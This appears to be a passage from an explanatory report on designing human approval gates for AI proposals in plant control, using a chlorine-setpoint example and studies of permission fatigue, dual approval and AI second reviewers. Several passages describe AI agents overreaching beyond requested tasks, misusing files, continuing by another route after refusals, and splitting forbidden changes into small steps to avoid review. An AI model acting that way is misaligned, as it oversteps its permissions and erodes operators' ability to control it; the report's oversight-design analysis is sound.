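Even a well-worded dialog loses its effect if people see it too often, which psychologists call habituation. For *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were more likely to consent when the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, and less likely when the buttons made clear that they had a choice. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that licence agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs without thinking. Operators also use office software and phones, so they may bring the habit to a plant's first approval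 dialog.

But people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Firefox users continued past only about a tenth of the warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites. Chrome users continued past 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, which often have a harmless cause. Firefox users continued past only a third of certificate warnings, so the warning's design may matter too, although the two browsers also attract different users.

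Programmers who work with AI agents are closer to an approver's position, because many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third that they skim them, and a fifth that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said "I stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

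The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so actual habits are probably worse. However, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which suggests that people save their attention for requests that look risky. The chlorine proposal doesn't look risky, because it is one small number inside the permitted range.

Salerno and colleagues also cite, as a case of approval fatigue, a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure alone can't show fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of the requests if 93% were sound.

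*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of harm. It analyses 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing files, some describing real damage or leaks and others only a weakness. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched on a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode" that turns off all prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that file contains. A few reports involved both problems.

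So review most often failed because nobody did it. Zhong and colleagues blame the number of prompts, which is plausible, though the reports can't prove it. People also post about disasters far more readily than about prompts that prevented them, so 105 out of 290 isn't a failure rate for human review.

Even if a plant removes the setting that turns prompts off, it can't force operators to keep reading them. Suppose an AI system makes 60 proposals in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes five minutes. Checking them all would take five hours. An operator with one hour to spare can give every proposal one minute, or give twelve of them the full five. Checking twelve properly is better if someone can pick out the twelve that most need checking.

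### Which changes need a person

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common way to choose which actions need a person's approval. Software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on an automatic list, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much harm they would do if wrong. The paper presents this as a design pattern and doesn't test it on people.

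A plant might sort its changes like this:

| Proposed change | Can staff undo the effect? | Harm if wrong | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the chlorine reading every 10 seconds instead of every 60 | Yes | Slight | Automatic |
| Raise the steam flow to the 80 °C vessel by 1 unit | Yes, and the thermometer gives warning | Slight | Automatic, with an alarm if the temperature departs from the prediction |
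| Lower the chlorine setpoint from 1.2 to 0.8 mg/L | Not once the water has left | Serious | Person |
| Switch off the low-chlorine alarm | Not if it hides a dosing fault | Serious | Forbidden |

Reversibility is easy to misjudge. An operator can always re-enter the old chlorine setpoint, but when half the tank is isolated, every reading looks normal, so nobody would know to do it.

A limit on step size does not prevent large changes made in small steps. If the AI system may lower chlorine by up to 0.1 mg/L without asking, it can go from 1.2 to 0.8 in four steps without anyone seeing a request. A fixed band prevents this. Even with half the tank isolated for repair, 1.0 mg/L just meets the disinfection requirement at the present flow of 250 m³ per hour. The works could therefore let the AI system choose any value between 1.0 and 1.2 while the flow stays at or below 250, and have it ask a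 person only for values below 1.0. This would remove many routine requests, and the repair could not make any of the automatic changes unsafe. In practice, engineers would set the lower limit a little above 1.0 to allow for meter error.

### When people write the rules themselves

Sorting in advance doesn't automatically protect anyone, as an August 2026 experiment shows. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required eleven of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

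One group of participants approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

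| | Asked every time (34 people) | Model review (44 people) | Own rules (35 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when shown to the participant | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

People who wrote their own rules got fewer requests but blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group did so under an "allow" rule. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants in this group chose "ask". Choosing "never" would not have hindered any assigned task, because none needed private information, but participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule.

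Yan added more people to the rules group late in the study without random assignment. That doesn't seem to explain the result, because in the initial randomised sample the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking every time (95% interval 10 to 40). However, that sample had only 16 people in the rules group. In the full sample, the difference between the rules and model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

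The approval rates need more caution, partly because participants had nothing real at stake. The 67% and the 40% also come from different mixes of people and actions, because the rules group saw a request only where they had chosen "ask". A proposal can also overreach without being wrong. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, approval falls to 32% in the group that decided every action and to 61% in the rules group.

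Plant engineers know their process and can decide far more in advance than a volunteer filling in four rules. But they could also overuse "ask", since it feels cautious and lets them put off a hard decision. Before putting a kind of change in that category, engineers should be able to name something the approver can check and the software can't. For chlorine below 1.0 mg/L, that is the tank volume in service. If they can't name anything, the change probably belongs on the automatic or the forbidden list.

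Operators' impressions won't show whether the sorting works. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that let the most overreach through.

A plant should also avoid using a language model to sort settings into categories. Yan separately tested a language model that classified software tools from their descriptions, and a simulated "never" rule based on its labels missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A control system has a fixed list of settings, so engineers can assign each one to a category by its address.

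### How often to check a long task

An AI system may also carry out a long sequence of steps, such as a start-up procedure, and somebody has to decide where a person should check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied this with agents that do office and everyday computer tasks. They first watched eight people supervise agents, and seven disliked checking only at the end. When participants found a wrong result, they typically went back through the steps to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo the work from there.

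Zhou and colleagues built a model that estimates how long these activities take and places regular checks to minimize the expected total. In a test with 48 people, checking along the way reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it.

A simplified calculation, which is not their model, shows why the best interval lies between the extremes. Suppose a task has 12 steps of 5 minutes each, and each step has a 5% chance of an error. A check takes 4 minutes and finds every error. The agent then repeats all the steps since the last check, this time correctly. With a check after every k steps, the expected time in minutes is:

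expected time = 60 + 4 × (12 ÷ k) + 60 × (1 − 0.95^k)

The 60 minutes are the work itself, the middle term is the time spent checking, and the last term is the expected time spent repeating steps.

| Check after | Checking | Repeating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 48 min | 3 min | 111 min |
| Every 2 steps | 24 min | 6 min | 90 min |
| Every 4 steps | 12 min | 11 min | 83 min |
| Every 6 steps | 8 min | 16 min | 84 min |
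| All 12 steps | 4 min | 28 min | 92 min |

Checking every fourth step takes the least time, and checking every sixth takes only slightly longer. But this comparison considers only time, and it assumes that repeating a step repairs the error. Zhou and colleagues also minimise time, which suits filling a shopping basket better than running a chemical plant. If step 7 drains a vessel into a river, repeating the step correctly doesn't recover the contents.

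A step like that needs its own check immediately beforehand. Suppose a wrong step 7 does harm equivalent to 1,000 minutes of work. A 5% chance of that harm is an expected loss of 50 minutes, so a 4-minute check is worth doing even if the approver catches only one error in ten. The AutoCAMS experiments showed that real checks miss errors, so both calculations overstate the benefit of checking.

#### Asking again after a refusal

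A refusal can also lead to more requests. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

If an approver at the water works rejects 0.8 mg/L, the AI system might propose 0.85 and then 0.9. With half the tank isolated, these settings give 25.5 and 27 mg·min/L, so both still fail. If an approver catches 80% of wrong proposals and judges each attempt independently, the chance of approving at least one of the three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An approver who remembers the reason for the first refusal would do better, but the next request may go to someone else.

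Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users either refuse one action or rule out a whole approach. The chlorine screen could offer "reject this value" and "no reduction below 1.0 until the tank repair is finished". If the user chose the second, the software would block the later attempts without asking anyone.

### Confirmations that demand some thought

When a request does reach a person, the confirmation can require more than a click. It can include a "cognitive forcing function", researchers' term for a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these with 199 online participants, who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI system. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it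 only if they requested it.

People in these groups still followed some wrong suggestions, but fewer than people who saw only the suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The designs that helped most got the lowest ratings, so a plant that chose its confirmation by asking operators which one they liked might well pick the least effective.

In a later study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not take longer. At an approval gate, the same step could lower the approval rate for legitimate changes as well as unsafe ones.

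#### Entering a value before seeing the AI's

At the water works, the screen could hide the AI system's figure of 500 m³ and first display the question "How much of the contact tank is in service now?" An operator who knows about the repair enters 250. The software recalculates disinfection with that volume and displays the result, a failing 24 mg·min/L, beside the AI system's 48. An operator who isn't sure can say so, and the software then holds the proposal until somebody has phoned the maintenance supervisor.

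The confirmation question should concern an assumption that no instrument measures and that could plausibly be wrong by more than the safety margin. "What will the chlorine reading be after the change?" also makes the operator commit to an answer first, but the answer is 0.8, the AI system agrees, and the operator feels reassured without checking any such assumption.

Even with this confirmation, operators will learn to type 500 without thinking if the whole tank is in service on 99 days out of 100. The software should never fill in the number for them, and it should prompt them for it only when nobody has confirmed the volume recently.

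#### Naming the fact that would make the change wrong

Another option is to have the approver complete the sentence "This change would be wrong if ...". An operator might write "part of the tank is out of service" and then realise that this needs checking. Because the operator writes the answer, it can cover something that neither the AI system nor the engineers thought to list, such as a valve that a fitter closed without telling anyone.

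An old psychology study gives this some support. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that people judged evidence about the death penalty with less bias if they first considered how they would have judged it with the opposite result. Telling them to be fair did not have the same effect. That task is very different from approving setpoints, and the method seems not to have been tested with plant operators. A busy operator may write "n/a" or paste in yesterday's answer. Requiring a written answer is probably worth the effort only for rare, serious changes.

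#### A forced delay

A delay is the easiest to build, since the software only has to keep the "approve" button inactive for, say, 30 seconds. That gives people time to notice a slip and discourages reflexive clicking, and half a minute hardly matters when the water spends an hour in the tank. But a delay gives the operator no new information, so someone who has never heard of the repair still won't know about it when the 30 seconds are up. An operator with other work may also look away until the button becomes active.

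More demanding confirmations can be harmful when a change is urgent. In the earlier example, rising flow had made 1.2 mg/L unsafe, and the operator needed to approve 1.6 mg/L promptly. Requiring a phone call first would have kept under-disinfected water flowing to the town. The works could reasonably require a more demanding confirmation for lowering chlorine than for raising it within the permitted range.

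### Approving actions or supervising outcomes

Critics of approval gates regard approving every action as an empty formality. They argue that the person clicks "yes" a hundred times, understands few of the requests and takes the blame when one goes wrong. They think the AI system should work without these approvals and people should judge the result.

Zhong and colleagues apply this argument to computer files. Their file system holds an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user has reviewed the overall result and decided whether to keep it. While the agent works, the system asks the user about sensitive access that can't be undone, such as reading a secret key. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the changes were still on hold, so a user could have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, the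 agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

Plants already supervise outcomes at the lowest level of control, where nobody approves each adjustment a chlorine controller makes to its dosing pump. Letting an AI system choose the controller's target could be seen as extending the same arrangement up one level.

The opposing argument is that a physical process can't be put on hold this way. Once the controller has the new setpoint, the water is already changing, and it may be in the mains before anyone sees a result. The Hawaii alert had the same problem. According to Wiley, the agency cancelled it after five minutes, which stopped further transmission but could not recall the messages already on people's phones. The official correction took 38 minutes. IndustriConnect supports this view for safety-critical writes.

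Which side is right depends on the change. Engineers can keep an edited control program in a project file and test it on an emulator, then review the whole result before it reaches the controller, much as Zhong and colleagues propose for files. A small steam increase reaches the plant before anyone can review its result, but the thermometer shows a problem in time to correct it. Watching the outcome of the chlorine change would reveal nothing, so the approval before the write is the last good chance to stop it.

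No published trial seems to have compared the two arrangements in a working plant. A plant can shift some changes from operator confirmation to software by measuring more. If the water works fitted position sensors to the tank's isolation valves, software could calculate the contact time from the volume actually in service. It could then block the 0.8 mg/L setting during the repair and allow it afterwards, and the operator would have one less request to read.

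## Does a second signature catch what the first missed?

For its most serious changes, a plant may want dual approval, which requires two authorised people to approve a change before it takes effect. Both people tend to miss the same wrong proposals, so the second approval usually catches fewer of them than it would if their mistakes were independent. If each person misses one wrong proposal in five, both would miss one in twenty-five if their mistakes were independent, but the actual share is usually higher.

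There are several ways two people at the water works could check the proposal to lower the chlorine setpoint. Two operators could discuss it at one screen. The operator on shift could approve it and pass it to a supervisor, who sees the first approval and adds another. Or the supervisor could receive the proposal without the operator's verdict and check it against separate evidence, such as the positions of the tank's isolation valves. The log would show two names in every case, but if neither person has heard about the repair, only the valve check is likely to reveal it.

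### What the security standard asks for

The authorisation rules in IEC 62443-3-3, an international standard on control system security, call for control systems to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process (requirement SR 2.1, enhancement 4). The standard's guidance gives the example of a setpoint change in a critical process, and advises against dual approval where people need an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown.

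The standard has four security levels, and this enhancement applies only at level 4, which is meant to withstand skilled attackers with extensive resources. A plant that aims for level 3 can comply without it. Level 3 does require a supervisor override, but that lets a supervisor temporarily bypass the usual permissions and adds no second check.

The standard includes dual approval mainly for security. An attacker who steals one operator's password can't lower the chlorine without a second person's approval. The requirement specifies how many people must approve a change, but not what the second person should examine.

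The same is true of the products. SEW-Eurodrive's *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, a checklist from a German maker of motor drives, lists the equivalent requirement for individual devices as "Double consent" without describing how two people would give it. Control-room software is more specific. In AVEVA's System Platform, for example, engineers can mark a value for "verified write". The operator enters the new value and a password, and a second person must enter their own name and password before the software writes it. Plants often call these two people the performer and the verifier. Their signatures show that somebody used two accounts, but not whether the verifier reviewed the proposal before typing a password.

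### How much two people can miss together

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, warned engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents against treating human errors as independent. In one of their examples, an operator has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and the system works if either is open. If the operator has a 1 in 100 chance of forgetting each valve, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of forgetting both. But an operator who forgets one may be certain to forget the other, in which case the chance of forgetting both is 1 in 100.

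The handbook's method has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula. Applied to two approvers, it becomes:

chance that the second person misses a proposal the first has missed = a + (1 − a) × N

*N* is the chance that the second person would miss a wrong proposal when judging independently, and *a* is how much the second judgment depends on the first, from 0 to 1. One way to read the formula is that the second person repeats the first person's mistake in a fraction *a* of cases and judges independently in the rest. The table assumes that each person alone misses 20% of wrong proposals.

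| Dependence | a | Formula | Second person misses what the first missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 31% | 6.3% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |

A second signature could therefore cut the unsafe approval rate to a fifth of its former value or leave it unchanged, and a plant can't look up which row applies to it. Yang and Park point out that the values of a never had a documented basis. They also note that the handbook recommended revising the values when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

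Yang and Park's estimates range from 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions by student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Each estimate is based on only one or two cases in which both actions failed. The estimates also concern successive actions by the same student, so they are weak evidence about two people checking one proposal.

#### Dependence without contact

Two approvers can be highly dependent even if they never speak and neither sees the other's verdict, because some wrong proposals are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 80% of wrong proposals are easy, and an approver misses 5% of those. The other 20% are hard, and an approver misses 80% of them. Overall, each person misses 20%:

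0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.20

If two people judge each proposal separately, the share that both miss is:

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.80² = 0.13

That is slightly worse than the "high dependence" row, and nearly all the proposals that get through are hard ones. The chlorine proposal is hard in this sense if the screen doesn't show the repair. Keeping the approvers apart would stop one from influencing the other, but it wouldn't inform either of them about the repair.

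#### The cost in sound proposals

A second approver can also reject sound proposals. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 10 of them wrong, one approver caught 8 of the wrong ones and rejected 49.5 of the sound ones. If two such approvers judge independently and either can block a change, they catch 9.6 wrong proposals and reject about 96.5 sound ones. Adding the second approver therefore stops 1.6 more wrong changes but rejects 47 more sound ones, or about 29 for each additional wrong change stopped.

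Requiring a second signature may still be worthwhile for chlorine, but it wouldn't be for small changes to steam flow. The plant can reduce the drawbacks by holding a proposal when the two signers disagree, so that they can compare their reasons. If the supervisor objects because half the tank is isolated, a phone call can settle the matter. An operator shouldn't be able to get around the objection by asking a different colleague to sign.

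### What happens when people check in pairs

Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment that compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simplified flight simulation. An automated aid told them when to press a button, such as when a gauge entered its red zone. Six of its instructions contradicted the gauges or the map, and it failed to announce six events. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the same display while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

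On average, the crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. The report gives only the combined averages. By a rough calculation, if the two members of a pair had caught errors independently, students alone would have followed about 3.9 wrong instructions and pairs about 2.6, for an overall average of 3.25. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would probably have detected a gap that large. Skitka and colleagues later published the comparison in a journal as *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

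Showing crews the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid also made no difference, and telling them that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect. Training that explained how people over-rely on automated aids did help. Crews with that training followed 2.6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training.

The co-pilots had a few seconds to object and no button of their own, so their situation was much more like two people sharing a screen than two people signing separately. They were also students with other work to do. In a companion study at NASA, real pilots in two-person crews also followed wrong automated advice, but the study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

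#### Relying on the other person

Reduced effort may be part of the problem. People often try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three came up with 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

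Dual approval gives both people a reason to relax. The operator knows that the supervisor will look at the proposal later, and the supervisor knows that the operator has already checked it. A small drop in care can cancel the benefit of the second signature. Suppose one person working alone misses 20% of wrong proposals. If adding a second person raises each one's miss rate to 31%, then with high dependence the two together still miss 20%, even though the plant has doubled the review work. With full independence, each person's miss rate could rise to about 45% before the benefit disappeared.

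Williams, Harkins and Latané found that people stopped loafing when they believed others could identify their individual contribution. An approval log that lists two names under one decision doesn't quite identify what each person contributed. Each person could instead record a separate verdict with the evidence for it, such as "valve position seen at 14:05". If the change turned out to be wrong, the log would show what each person had checked.

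#### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have more experience with double checks than most control rooms, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched about 300 nurses give more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. When the rules required a double check, the second nurse checked independently for only about 1% of doses. For more than 90%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

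Compulsory double-checking wasn't associated with a significantly lower error rate. The study provides very little evidence about how well independent checks work, though, because hardly any took place. Errors were less common in doses that nurses double-checked voluntarily. Voluntary checks may work better because the nurse has a particular doubt to resolve, or the nurses who volunteer for them may be more careful generally. In an earlier review, Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence that two nurses catch more errors than one.

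The finding about independence probably carries over best to a control room. An operator will naturally say, "I'm lowering chlorine in Tank 2 to 0.8, can you sign?", which tells the colleague the expected answer before they check. A rule that requires a second signature will mostly produce checks like this unless the software makes independent ones easier.

### Three approvals for one false belief

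In August 2020, Citibank, which handled loan payments for the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's software, Flexcube, could process this transaction only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, staff had to direct it to an internal "wash account".

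On the Flexcube screen, they directed the line labelled "PRINCIPAL" to the internal account. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that they also needed to select the lines "FRONT" and "FUND". Nobody did, and the bank wired about $894 million of its own money to the lenders.

The bank required three people to approve such a payment. According to the trial court's findings, one contractor entered the transaction, a second contractor checked it, and a senior manager at Citibank gave the final approval. All three believed, contrary to the software's manual, that changing the "PRINCIPAL" line was enough. If each had independently missed one error in five, all three would have missed the same error less than 1% of the time. But someone who thinks one line is enough will approve the payment if that line is filled in correctly, and checking it more carefully will only make them more confident.

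Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't state how much. Since $7.8 million was supposed to leave, the warning matched what everybody expected. A screen that showed the total about to go out next to the total the bank intended to send would have exposed the error, because the second person could have compared the two amounts without knowing what "FRONT" and "FUND" meant.

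Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and recovered about $385 million from recipients, according to the legal-research site Midpage (2022). In 2021 the trial court let the remaining lenders keep roughly $500 million, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022.

The payment was a data-entry error by people, not an AI system's proposal, but it closely resembles the chlorine example. In both, the approvers can read everything on the screen correctly and still be wrong about what will happen, because they share an assumption that the screen doesn't test.

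### Giving the second person something different to check

Suppose an operator at the water works reads the chlorine screen, sees 500 m³ and a passing result of 48 mg·min/L, and approves the change. A supervisor then reads the same screen. If neither has heard about the repair, both will approve, and reading more carefully will make little difference. In the formula, a is close to 1 for this proposal.

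Now suppose the second person is a maintenance technician who never looks at the screen. Asked which parts of contact tank 2 are in service, the technician walks to the isolation valves and reports that half the tank is shut off. The software recalculates disinfection for half a tank and blocks the change. This works even if the technician knows nothing about disinfection. One person who checks the tank is more useful here than two who read the screen, so a plant that can do only one check should check the tank.

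A second reviewer's independence probably depends most on using different evidence from the first. In Yang and Park's preliminary analysis, estimated dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when two actions involved different areas of the simulator's display, which is weak evidence for this. But two areas of one display can still show a tank volume drawn from the same stored figure.

A second reviewer is more useful if they have a different job from the first, because they know different things. Two control-room operators on the same shift have attended the same handover and probably missed the same phone call about a repair. A maintenance planner is much more likely to know about the repair, and a process engineer is more likely to question a tank's baffling factor. For a change to program logic, the engineer who wrote the request might check whether the new program does what the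 machine needs, while a colleague from operations looks for conditions the request left out. Reviewers must also be in a position to refuse, and a trainee who countersigns for the shift manager has an obvious reason to approve.

The software should hide the first verdict until the second person has recorded their own. It can also hide the AI system's figures, as in the earlier design where the operator enters the tank volume first. Hiding the verdict helps, but it only prevents the second person from following the first, so the two should still check separate evidence.

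Meeting these conditions takes time, and some plants can't always do it. A small water works may have only one operator on duty at night, who could phone a supervisor at home. But a supervisor who hears only "it's 0.8, the calculation passes" has even less information than someone at the screen, so it would be better to send a picture of the valve position. If nobody can supply separate evidence, the works can keep the present setpoint until morning if it is still safe. When rising flow has made 1.2 mg/L too low, the operator should be able to raise the setpoint alone and have a colleague review the change afterwards.

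Before a plant adds a second signature, its engineers should be able to give an example of a wrong proposal that the second person would catch and the first would miss, and say what evidence would reveal it. If their only answer is as vague as "a fresh pair of eyes", the plant would probably gain more by giving the first person better information.

### An AI system as the second reviewer

A second AI system could review every proposal without getting tired or deferring to the shift manager. It could check all hundred devices in a bulk renaming, which people find tedious. Engineers could also test it on thousands of planted errors before trusting it. It could be very useful for catching mistakes in arithmetic or program logic.

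An AI reviewer's value depends on how well it does on the proposals that the first AI system got wrong, and its general accuracy may be a poor guide to that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Newer models may differ, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing setpoints, but buying the reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent.

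Two AI systems can also share data. The invented example below starts with ten wrong proposals, six based on outdated plant data and four on faulty reasoning.

| Second AI system | Data errors caught | Reasoning errors caught | Left for the human approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model reading the same database | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 7 |
| Weaker model reading valve positions and work orders | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 5 |

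In this example, the weaker model with separate data does better. The exact numbers don't matter. A model can't detect a closed valve, however well it reasons, if the closure doesn't affect any of its data.

The human approver's reaction matters just as much. Without a second AI system, an approver who misses 20% of wrong proposals would let through 2 of the 10. If knowing that an AI system has reviewed each proposal makes the approver less careful, the miss rate might rise to 35%. The approver would then let through about 2.5 wrong proposals with the stronger model (7 × 0.35), which is worse than having no second system. With the weaker model, the figure would be about 1.8 (5 × 0.35), which is barely an improvement. The rise to 35% is an assumption, but the concern is realistic, because the medical students missed more unsafe prescriptions when they believed software was checking for errors.

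The screen could address this by stating what the second system checked and what it couldn't, for example "Recalculated contact time from the proposal's figures. Tank volume not checked." Showing only the second system's objections wouldn't be enough, because the approver could take a lack of objections as approval.

The second AI system also shouldn't supply one of the two signatures that a security rule requires, at least if it shares credentials or a server with the first. An attacker who took over that server could both propose and approve a change, which dual approval is supposed to prevent.

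Timo Lindfors, who runs the network business of the IT supplier Advania, discussed networks in industrial plants with the Finnish trade publication ETN. He said that many critical sites already have a second expert check changes made by people, and that AI should face equivalent control. He also wants the AI to present, before making a change, a plan for undoing it. He imagines that monitoring could eventually detect the damage from an AI system's mistake, and that another AI system could link the damage to the change and reverse it.

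That could work well for a network, where a bad change often cuts a connection within seconds. It wouldn't help with the chlorine change, which leaves no fault in the readings for the second AI system to notice.

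## How should an approval connect to the plant's management of change?

Management of change (MOC) is a plant's formal procedure for reviewing changes. MOC and maintenance records contain facts the approver may not know, such as which equipment is out of service and which changes are temporary. At the water works, the record of the tank repair would reveal the mistake in the chlorine proposal if that record reached the approver in time.

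### What the US rule requires

The best-known MOC rule is part of the process-safety standard of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator. The standard applies to processes that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. DOE's *Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, reprints the MOC paragraph, 29 CFR 1910.119(l). Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. These procedures must cover five matters before any change. Applied to the chlorine proposal, they might look like this:

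| The rule asks for | A useful answer for the chlorine proposal |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | 0.8 mg/L for 60 minutes gives 48 mg·min/L, and the works needs 30 |
| Impact on safety and health | The water is safe only while at least 312.5 m³ of tank is in service |
| Changes to operating procedures | Crews must have the chlorine raised before they isolate half the tank |
| Necessary time period | Until 1 March, when the works will review it |
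| Authorisation | Process engineer and shift manager |

The second and third answers would have prevented the mistake, and neither appears in a proposal that gives only the old and new values. The employer must also inform and train the people whose work the change affects.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification. Replacing a worn dosing pump with the same model does not require MOC, but fitting one with twice the capacity does. The exemption is harder to apply to software. After a supplier updates the AI system, it may propose different settings even though the screen looks the same, so a plant should treat the update as a change.

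The US Environmental Protection Agency's version, *Management of change* in the Code of Federal Regulations, uses nearly the same words, as does Washington State's *Management of change* in the Washington Administrative Code. A water works that stores enough chlorine gas may fall under such rules. But the rules exist to prevent accidents with dangerous chemicals, so they may not require a review of a setpoint change that leaves too little chlorine in the water. The works would have to include such changes in its own MOC procedure.

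### Which control changes need a review

Moving a setpoint within limits the plant has already reviewed normally needs no MOC, because the operator is running the process as intended. Changing the limits usually does need one. OSHA's *Examples of Changes that Should Be Considered for Inclusion in the Scope*, a training handout, lists instrumentation, controls, interlocks, computerised systems and process limits among the changes an MOC procedure should consider.

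Changes to alarm settings usually need a review too. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm-management standard, treats management of change (MOC) as a stage in the life of an alarm system, although it doesn't prescribe a specific procedure. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) attributes alarm settings that change from one operator to the next to a lack of MOC procedures. Brown (2015), in *The importance and role of Management of Change in alarm rationalisation*, also calls MOC essential for alarm changes. Siemens and Brown's employer both sell to process plants, but their advice agrees with the standard.

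The rules are strictest for safety instrumented systems, the separate controllers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a clause from the 2004 US edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems. The clause requires procedures to initiate, document, review, implement and approve every change except a replacement in kind. It therefore covers a change to a shutdown limit, but not a routine change to a chlorine setpoint.

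Lowering the chlorine setpoint from 1.2 to 0.8 mg/L stays within the permitted range of 0.5 to 2.0, but it may not be routine under these rules, for two reasons. First, the low-chlorine alarm in the earlier example follows the setpoint, so the proposal also lowers an alarm limit from 0.9 to 0.5. The works could either review once the rule that ties the alarm to the setpoint, or send each such proposal for review. Second, as explained earlier, the permitted range is safe only with the whole tank in service.

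An exemption for moves within limits should also state the conditions under which the limits hold. For the works, that could be "0.5 to 2.0 mg/L with 500 m³ in service and flow up to 250 m³ per hour". If either condition fails, the software can apply a narrower range or send the proposal for review.

### A link that brings facts to the screen

The simplest link is a box where the approver types a management of change (MOC) number. This helps an auditor find the paperwork later, but an approver can copy the number without reading the record. A button that opens the MOC database is slightly better, though the AutoCAMS experiments showed that people don't always open relevant information. The software helps the approver more if it finds the relevant fact and shows it next to the value it affects.

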